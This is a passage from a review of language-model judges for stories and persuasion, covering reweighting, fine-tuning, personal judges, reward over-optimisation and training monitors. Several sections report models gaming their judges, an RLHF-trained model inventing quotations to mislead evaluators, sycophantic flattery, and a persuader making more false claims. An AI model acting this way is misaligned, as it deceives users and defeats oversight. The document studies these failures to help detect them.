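If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 65% of the time, and the developer has paid three times as much for no gain in accuracy.

Judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models judged 84 pairs that a decision model, a cheaper and faster alternative to a language-model judge, had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since people were unanimous on only five of the 72 pairs that had several raters.

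*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used a panel of three models to score analogies and blends of concepts, and one of the paper's authors rated 60 of them without seeing the scores. The human rating matched the panel's majority on 66% of 150 judgements and on 75% of the 96 where the panel was unanimous, which implies a match of only about 50% on the 54 where it split. These figures are rough because there was only one human rater, but they suggest that pairs a panel disagrees about should go to a person. The editors would still disagree with many of the panel's unanimous verdicts.

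### Changing how much each quality counts

A judge may notice that one story has a more original voice but still choose the other because the judge gives more weight to clarity. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these two steps separately. It had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner and decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and humour. The judges considered one attribute at a time and saw each pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million model calls.

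Judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, and those that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

The 85.9% figure excludes two judges with severe position bias, and with all 21 judges it is 83.6%. Both figures also include a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both display orders, so they omit many of the doubtful cases. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer (66.0%).

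Much, but not all, of the judges' disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weigh qualities. The clearest evidence is that when two judges agreed on every attribute for which both had a consistent answer, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 selected pairs. They agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but 57.6% of overall choices, although they compared only two or three attributes per pair.

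Cao and colleagues modelled the weighing step with logistic regression:

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) \approx \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is any general leaning towards A or B, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the only attributes are clarity and originality of voice, *b* is 0, and *d* is +1 when story A has more of the attribute and −1 when B does. Story A is clearer (*d*₁ = +1) and B has the more original voice (*d*₂ = −1). With a weight of 1.2 on clarity and 0.5 on voice, the sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) gives A a 67% chance of winning. If the weights change to 0.4 and 1.5, the sum is −1.1 and A's chance falls to 25%. The judge now picks B, although its comparisons of clarity and voice haven't changed.

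The first step was to fit the weights to each judge's own choices to find out what it favoured. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. Fitting the same judge on different halves of the data gave nearly the same weights, so these tendencies are stable. Weights for different judges correlated at about 0.61.

Adapting a judge meant fitting a new set of weights for each dataset, using the labels the judge was supposed to match in place of its own choices. The model and its attribute comparisons stayed the same. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. RM-Bench inflates the average gain because its answers differ so clearly in style that the attributes almost reveal the label. Without that dataset, the average gain is 4.0 points.

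Before this adjustment, the judges agreed with one another on 74% of the pairs. Two judges that are each right 66.5% of the time would agree on only about 55% if their mistakes were unrelated. A vote among these judges would therefore have corrected far fewer mistakes than one would expect from the simple calculation for panels.

The table compares reweighting with fine-tuning for the four judges that went through both. "All" means the full training set, which averages about 2,070 labels per dataset.

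| Method | Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 0 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting | 32 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Reweighting | 256 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting | All | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning | All | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

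With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning for all four judges, but with the full data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. With only 32 labels, two judges ended up slightly worse than before adaptation.

Comparing two stories by reweighting 87 attributes takes 174 calls to the model, because each attribute is judged in both orders. Using six well-chosen attributes takes only 12 calls and kept between 70% and 87% of the gain. The same six attributes can instead go into the prompt as a rubric, which doesn't specify how to weigh them when they conflict. The rubric did about as well as reweighting on Qwen3.5-27B but was 1.8 to 2.8 points worse on the other three judges.

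It's unclear how much of this carries over to fiction. The pairs are mostly general assistant answers, such as summaries, chat replies and answers to factual questions, and none of the 17 datasets is devoted to stories. Some of the labels come from AI models or benchmark answers instead of people's preferences. Judges may also agree less about which story has the better subtext than about which answer is more specific, and changing the weights can't make up for a quality the judge doesn't detect. The formula gives each attribute a fixed weight within a dataset, so it can't account for humor that improves a comic story but would spoil a ghost story.

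The idea itself suits fiction well, though. Marco and colleagues did something similar with their reader models, but used features a computer can measure directly. A magazine could try reweighting with a few hundred labelled pairs and a short list of attributes its editors care about.

### Fine-tuning on professional edits

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can pick up qualities that nobody thought to list. It also needs more labels, and they have to come from the group whose taste the judge is meant to predict. Fein and colleagues trained judges on tens of thousands of Reddit votes and reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, but few developers could buy that many judgments from professional writers.

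In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues used edits to get more training data from each expert. The experts edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, making about eight changes to each. The draft and the edited version each had a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers turned each paragraph into four training examples, so 1,000 paragraphs gave 4,000 examples. Two of the four showed both versions, once in each order, with the edited one marked as better. The other two each showed a single version with its score.

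Training on scores helped more than training on pairs. ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it, averaged 67.7% on the Writing Quality benchmark when trained on pairs alone, 73.4% on scores alone and 74.3% on both. Most of the improvement over pairs alone came from the stories in *Art or Artifice?*, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 80.6%. A pair shows only that the edit helped, while the scores also show by how much and put paragraphs about different subjects on one scale.

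Easily detected AI text inflates the 74.3%, since a program that only detects AI writing averaged 65.0%. The judge scored near chance on crowd votes, which suggests that learning professional editors' taste didn't help it predict what ordinary users prefer.

A test with expert readers avoided the detection problem because models had written all the texts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Models trained on the professional edits then wrote 20 revisions of each draft, and the judge scored them. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the original, a randomly chosen revision and the revision the judge had scored highest.

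The judge's favourite had the best average rank, 1.58, followed by the random revision at 2.09 and the draft at 2.26. The experts and the judge preferred the same text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the judge's scores were more than one point apart. An individual expert agreed with the judge only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points. Magazine editors could trust the judge when the gap is wide and read the close pairs themselves.

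The overall 66% agreement partly reflects how often the experts preferred revisions to drafts. The researchers had discarded every revision that the judge scored below its draft, so the judge favoured the revision in every such comparison. The gap between the judge's favourite and the random revision is better evidence of the judge's taste, since both had passed the same filter.

Training on edits also gave the judge little information about very good human prose, because the data contained only AI drafts and corrected AI drafts. The researchers therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the writing prompts were short. But the added scores were based on the writers' standing, not on anyone's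 assessment of the individual paragraphs. As with the expert-aligned rubrics, some of the gap may come from the judge recognising who wrote the text.

### Judges fitted to one reader

If the editors disagree, a judge fitted to their pooled choices may match none of them well. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person's past verdicts help a model predict the next ones. Thirty-two trained annotators compared assistant answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could pick either answer or neither. The researchers gave the model one to eight of a person's verdicts in its prompt, sometimes with a transcript of the person explaining them, and had it predict 60 others by the same person.

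Adapting the judge this way raised accuracy over the shared judge by an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The best overall setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight examples with explanations. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness, compared with 48.2% for the shared judge, and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 50.0%. The researchers chose this setting after trying 64 combinations on the same test items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Four examples did almost as well as eight. Adding records of people's clicks and reading times usually made the predictions worse.

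Examples from anyone might help by showing the model what the task looks like, so He et al. replaced each person's examples with those of other annotators. People's own examples did better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The method therefore captured a little about individual taste, but on average it was not significantly better than always guessing the person's most common answer. People who often answered "neither" or often disagreed with the majority were the hardest to predict, and they have the most to gain from a personal judge.

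Hirota and colleagues found larger gains on some criteria for judging business ideas. When GPT-5 mini predicted an expert's scores for whether an idea met a real need, it reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 with examples from other experts and 0.40 with examples from that expert. Using the expert's own examples also raised alpha from 0.05 to 0.26 on market size, but lowered it from −0.03 to −0.12 on competitive advantage.

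Part of the gain comes from learning how strict an expert is. For example, an expert gave an idea for applying a patent to medical records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personal judge also gave it a 2, while the judge given other experts' examples gave it a 4. Learning strictness alone would be little help to an editor who only wants to know which of two stories is better. But in tests with Qwen judges, the personal ones were also better at finding the top half of an expert's list on five of the six qualities, and strictness doesn't affect that ranking.

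For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers to choose the excerpt they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The excerpts were 150 words long and came from novels, poems and amateur stories, some of them written by AI. Readers of the same pairs agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14). The researchers trained a separate ModernBERT model for each reader on 90 of the pairs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every pair had been tested. They report 75.8% accuracy for these personal models and 67.7% for a model that predicted the majority preference of three readers.

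The 8-point difference doesn't measure the gain from personalisation, because the two kinds of model had different targets. The 75.8% is also too high, because the researchers checked the model on the test pairs after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best result. With only ten test pairs, a model that guessed at random and independently on each pass would get a best score of 74% on average. Successive passes give similar answers, so the real inflation must be smaller, but these figures don't show how much taste the models had learned. The majority model's score was much less affected because it had about 200 test pairs each time. The finding that 15 labelled pairs are enough for about 70% accuracy has the same weakness as the 75.8%.

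Their simpler models give better evidence that individual taste can be learned. Logistic regression, which didn't involve picking the best pass, predicted readers' choices better than o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, which reached only 55% to 56% with five of the reader's choices in the prompt. Asking readers about their favourite genres and what they valued in a book added little.

*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger improvement on complete stories, but the result is hard to interpret. Its method predicted three experts' verdicts on the creativity of 48 stories and raised Cohen's kappa from 0.11–0.17 to 0.36–0.43. The baseline models, which had ordinary fine-tuning, were already given the expert's identity, so the improvement doesn't measure the benefit of a personal judge over a shared one. The new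 method also used the experts' written explanations of their verdicts.

Developers sometimes ask a judge how well a text suits a particular person without using any of that person's verdicts. *APM* (2026) shows that these scores are easy to inflate. Telling Qwen3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well raised the judge's personalisation score by 369%, although the judge had no information about the user. Giving the judge a description of the user reduced the inflation but did not remove it. The editors could test for this by having the judge score the same story for two people with opposite tastes. If both scores are high, the judge is probably responding to a personal tone rather than to either reader's taste.

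## Training writers and persuaders against a judge

A judge that picks the same story as a magazine's editors in three out of four pairs could help them sort submissions. Its mistakes matter much more if the editors use its verdicts to train a story-writing model. Accuracy on fixed pairs is an average over stories that people wrote without the judge in mind, but a model in training keeps producing new stories and learns to write whatever the judge rewards, including the kinds of stories it overrates.

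Suppose the judge overrates any story that ends with the narrator waking from a dream. If only one test story in 200 ends like that, the flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy. But once the writer produces such an ending by chance, the judge rewards it and training makes it more common. After a few thousand stories, the judge could be wrong about most of what the writer produces.

Random errors cause trouble too, because a text with a very high score has probably been lucky. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a text that scores *s* points above average has an expected quality of

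$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

above average. If quality and error vary equally, a story that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. Quality still rises in this case, at half the rate the scores suggest. For training to make the stories worse, the judge's errors have to get worse as the writer moves away from the kind of text the judge learned from.

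### Early measurements of over-optimisation

Developers had often seen a judge's score rise while quality fell, but measuring this with people takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a writer against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

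They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the writer produces *n* answers and the judge picks one. In both cases the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer's probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The constant α reflects how much the judge helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly its errors offset that help. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

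Among the small judges, those with more parameters or more training labels generally led to better results. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the true score at a given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

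How far to push a writer therefore depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the relationship for a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. With *M* comparisons to train the judge and a limit of *K* on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

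$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once *K* passes about log *M*, raising it further risks over-optimisation. Extra labels help slowly, as going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only about a quarter. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. The prompts covered code, mathematics and other topics, so the formula still needs testing on fiction with human readers.

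### Story writers trained by small judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) took the same approach to creative writing. Every model in its main experiment came from the open Qwen3 family.

1. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of LitBench stories, labelled by Reddit votes. This reference judge outputs only a verdict. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.
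2. The reference judge labelled about 21,800 pairs of human stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. The answer-only judges learned to output the verdict directly. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.
3. A writer model produced two stories for each prompt, and a small judge compared them in both orders. If its two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise, DPO made the preferred story more likely. Because the pairs come from the current version of the writer, this method is called online DPO.
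4. Every ten training steps, the writer produced stories for a fixed set of prompts. The reference judge compared stories from different versions and writers, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on fixed pairs at every size. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Imitating a larger model's reasoning had raised it only to 64.7%, which fits the poor results for imitated reasoning on LitBench.

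The judges' ranking mostly reversed when they were used to train writers. The table compares the best version of each writer, as rated by the reference judge. A positive lead means the answer-only judge trained the better writer.

| Writer size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval | Implied share of wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
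| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons. Each row compares just two training runs, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gaps.

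One run, in which a 4-billion-parameter writer was trained against a reasoning judge of the same size, shows over-optimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. A 302-point drop means the reference judge would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. Single ratings are noisy, but the fall is much larger than the 76-point difference between the writer's ratings at steps 450 (577) and 460. Across the eight settings, writers trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their best and final versions, and those trained with answer-only judges lost 60.

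A judge's own training can also go on too long. One reasoning judge matched the reference on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better writer. Reinforcement learning checks only whether the final verdict is right, so Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that a judge may learn reasoning that works on human stories but fails on a model's new ones, though they can't test this with their data.

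The judge's accuracy still matters. Writers reached higher peak ratings with trained judges than with untrained ones, and a larger judge usually helped even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. A 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Loosening the penalty for drift also helped in the range tested, so these writers' ratings may still have had room to rise before peaking.

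No human reader judged the stories, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. The reference judge learned from votes on human-written stories but rated machine-written ones. Crowdworkers only modestly favoured the machine-written stories that Fein and colleagues' best reward model had ranked highest. The reference judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that the reasoning judges lack.

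Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, compare stories from the best writers in two of the settings. It preferred the writer trained by the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to show a clear preference. It chose that writer in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion, while the reference judge's ratings imply about 27 and 33. The samples are small, but both shortfalls suggest that the reference judge's ratings overstated that writer's advantage.

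The two kinds of judge differed in how they had been trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the problem. Even so, a practical lesson for developers is to choose between judges by training a small writing model with each and showing the results to readers.

### A test with human readers

*Rewarding Creativity* showed its results to people. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba built a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model that continues a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. The model wrote several continuations for each prompt. The researchers picked one at random as the reference, and the judge gave each of the others +1 if it was better than the reference and −1 if it was worse.

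The judge matched professional screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for the best scalar reward model. Human annotators then compared the trained writer model's stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Preferred the trained writer | Tie | Preferred the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
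| A writer trained with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The top row is the best evidence that training against a judge can produce stories that people like better. It compares the writer with its own earlier version. Both versions had received extra training on fiction, so that training can't explain the result, though it may explain part of the win over Gemini.

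The more accurate judge trained the better writer here, unlike in most of the settings that Raychev and colleagues tested. But their judges were all far better than chance after training, while the less accurate judge here scored 54.1% on 500 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A writer can't learn much from such a judge. The experiment therefore supports avoiding very weak judges, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps when two judges are about equally accurate.

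It is also unclear whose preferences the judge learned. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters, plus others on which several models agreed, but an appendix attributes the training preferences to models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude. If most labels came from models, the judge may have learned the preferences those models share, though the screenwriters' labels in the test still provide an independent check.

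### Losing variety

Someone comparing two stories can't tell that the writer has used the same opening for hundreds of other prompts. In one setting of the Qwen3 experiment, the writer and the answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, and 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the writer shared the same opening line. Stories became more similar in style with both kinds of judge, but the version trained by the reasoning judge repeated fewer lines. The reference judge still rated that version well below the one with the repeated opening.

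Even a mild preference can narrow a writer this much, because training applies it over and over. Zhang and colleagues' model of typicality bias, in which raters add a bonus of α log π_ref for familiar wording, shows how. If the base model π_ref is also the starting point for RLHF, the known best solution becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

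where β is now the strength of the penalty for drift. Say a writer has three equally good ways to open a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α/β is 5, training raises each probability to the sixth power, and after rescaling the shares are about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The favourite opening has taken over without being any better than the other two. A weaker penalty for drift makes this worse.

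Imitation training, as well as training against a judge, can reduce the variety of a model's writing. In OLMo-2 and Zephyr, imitation training increased the predictability of stories more than any other training stage. But *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced variety further than imitation training had. To measure how much of the loss is due to the judge, a developer has to compare the model with its version from just before preference training.

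One remedy, from separate work by Chung and colleagues in 2025, adds a term to the DPO loss for deviation, meaning how much a story differs from others written for the same prompt. Under ordinary DPO, if nine out of ten winning stories open in a lighthouse, the model mostly learns to open stories in lighthouses. The extra term gives the tenth story more weight, which encourages the model to keep other openings. The method works only as well as its measure of difference, because a story can differ from the rest by being incoherent, and the preference labels have to rule such stories out.

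Newer methods try to bring back some of the base model's range. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, trained models to mark passages where the text should become freer and more like a base model's. Annotators rated the resulting stories as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning. That training makes the model lose its ability to follow instructions, so the method restores it by adding back part of the difference between the original base model and its assistant version.

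### Persuaders selected by a judge

When optimising for persuasion, researchers can train the judge on measured effects, which is an advantage over optimising for literary quality. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most of them talked to a model that tried to persuade them on a political issue. They rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

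The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict belief change from the conversation so far. They then used it as the reward model for best-of-*n* selection. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the top one. The persuader never changed. Choosing the best of 12 gives a divergence of about 1.6 per reply by Gao and colleagues' formula, which is fairly gentle optimisation.

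Selection raised the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, saw its effect rise from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

Selection helped commercial models much less, by an average of 0.63 points. The paper suggests that post-training made their replies more alike. If so, the loss of variety that harms a story writer also limits a judge, because choosing among 12 similar replies gains little.

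The gain came with a loss of accuracy. Using the reward model to choose the Llama models' replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation training raised it by 4.89 points. GPT-4o with search checked the claims, and its ratings on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Selected replies added about 1.15 factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims was the best predictor of persuasion throughout the study. But when the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and persuaded people no better. The judge probably favoured replies with many factual claims, and a model pushed to make more claims gets more of them wrong. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, conversations averaged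 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations.

This is stronger evidence than the story experiments offer, because the final test measured belief change in new participants. But it doesn't show that training on belief change caused the result. To show that, the researchers would have needed a second reward model, trained on ordinary preferences, to choose among the same replies.

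### Preference training that added nothing measurable

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (October 2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Each person rated their position before and after every text. A control group read neutral texts, and the others read texts personalised to them.

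The researchers took an open model that had been made willing to write persuasive text and fine-tuned it to imitate persuasive arguments. They then trained it further on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, using a variant of DPO. GPT-4 wrote the texts for another group.

| Source of the texts | Readers | Average change in position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Starting model | 164 | 0.103 |
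| After imitation training | 175 | 0.178 |
| After preference training | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Imitation training raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations (*d* = 0.30). Preference training added a further 0.03, which could easily be chance. With about 175 readers in each group, the margin of error on that second figure is about 0.21, so the true benefit could be anything from about −0.18 to 0.24, which is nearly as large as the estimated effect of imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

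The preference step also trained the model less intensively than imitation did. It made three passes through its data instead of ten, and its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was at most a tenth of any the researchers tried for imitation. They chose the settings by asking another model whether the output was coherent or gibberish. That check guards against breaking the model, but it doesn't favor settings that make the model more persuasive.

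The labels may have been a bigger problem than the size of the preference training step. The researchers built the pairs from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion data, which they had already used for imitation, and chose as the winner of each pair the argument whose reader had moved further. But in that data, how far one reader moved was only weakly related to how far another reader of the same argument moved, so many arguments probably won because they had a more persuadable reader. A stronger preference step on those pairs might only have taught the model more noise. Testing this would require many readers for each argument and training at several strengths.

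The two persuasion studies do not contradict each other. Dalmiere and colleagues trained directly on a fixed set of pairs, so their experiment had no judge to score new texts. The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was trained on tens of thousands of conversations and chose among newly generated replies. Before imitation training, the Llama models could already follow detailed instructions on how to persuade, while the open model in the smaller study had not yet learned from persuasive arguments and had more to gain from imitating them.

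The smaller study as a whole calls for caution because its personalised GPT-4 arguments moved people no more than neutral text did, while in the British experiments a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points out of 100. The later statistical analysis is also hard to reconcile with the plain averages, which are almost equal for the preference-trained and imitation-trained models. The analysis puts the preference-trained model well below the imitation-trained one for readers with typical starting views.

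### More convincing without being more correct

The reward model in the British study learned from changes in people's beliefs, whereas most reward models learn from people's opinions of answers. People can mistake a confident answer for a correct one, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training leads models to exploit this.

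In the main task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning against one of two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and another trained on people's ratings of arguments in this kind of task. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide which option was correct. In a programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

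| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two easy programming tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented quotations and statistics to support wrong answers, and argued for those answers more consistently than before. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

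Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its judge had no means of rewarding correct answers.

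Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the writer and the judge, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but again shortened the writer's passages and hid them from the judge, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The corrected model might still be more convincing than its earlier version on the questions it gets wrong.

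The original results are weak evidence about preference training in general, but they show what can happen when a judge can't check the facts, which is normal in persuasive writing. A judge comparing two leaflets for a new tram line usually has no access to the passenger forecasts or the budget, so an invented figure can score as well as a real one. Giving the judge those documents is the obvious first step, just as giving it the passages was.

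Models trained on people's approval also tend to agree with the user, sometimes at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) attributes this finding to earlier research by Sharma and colleagues. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. A campaign group that trains a persuader on approval could end up with one that mostly tells supporters of the tram that they are right.

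### What to monitor during training

The judge's score can't reveal over-optimisation, because it rises whether or not the writing improves. A developer needs to save versions of the writer at regular intervals and have people compare each version's texts blind with the starting model's. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 points, small enough to detect a fall from 65% preferred to 50%. Between human tests, a second judge from another model family can evaluate the texts. If the two judges start to disagree more often, another human test is due.

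Some of the human labels should go to pairs of texts by the current writer. The judge's accuracy on those pairs matters more than its accuracy on the old test set, and a drop means that the writer now produces text unlike the text the judge was trained on. The developer can then add the new labels to the judge's training data or go back to an earlier version of the writer. Divergence from the starting model is also worth recording, but not for comparing training methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-*n* for the same improvement.

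Checking for lost variety requires comparing many texts. Counting repeated opening lines across a few hundred prompts takes minutes and would have caught the 94%. Generating ten stories from a single prompt shows whether the writer still produces more than one idea. Length, formatting and stock endings are also worth tracking across many texts, since a sudden rise in any of them often indicates a flaw in the judge.

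A developer training a persuader should track how many factual claims it makes, what share of them are accurate, and how much it changes the beliefs of people who had no part in training the judge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests also measuring how often a model agrees with prompts that imply something false. Running the same set of these prompts on every saved version would show whether training is making the persuader more likely to agree with its readers' mistakes.

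The highest-rated version will have been rated highest partly because of luck, for the same reason that a story gets a very high score partly because of luck. Its final test should therefore use new prompts and new readers.
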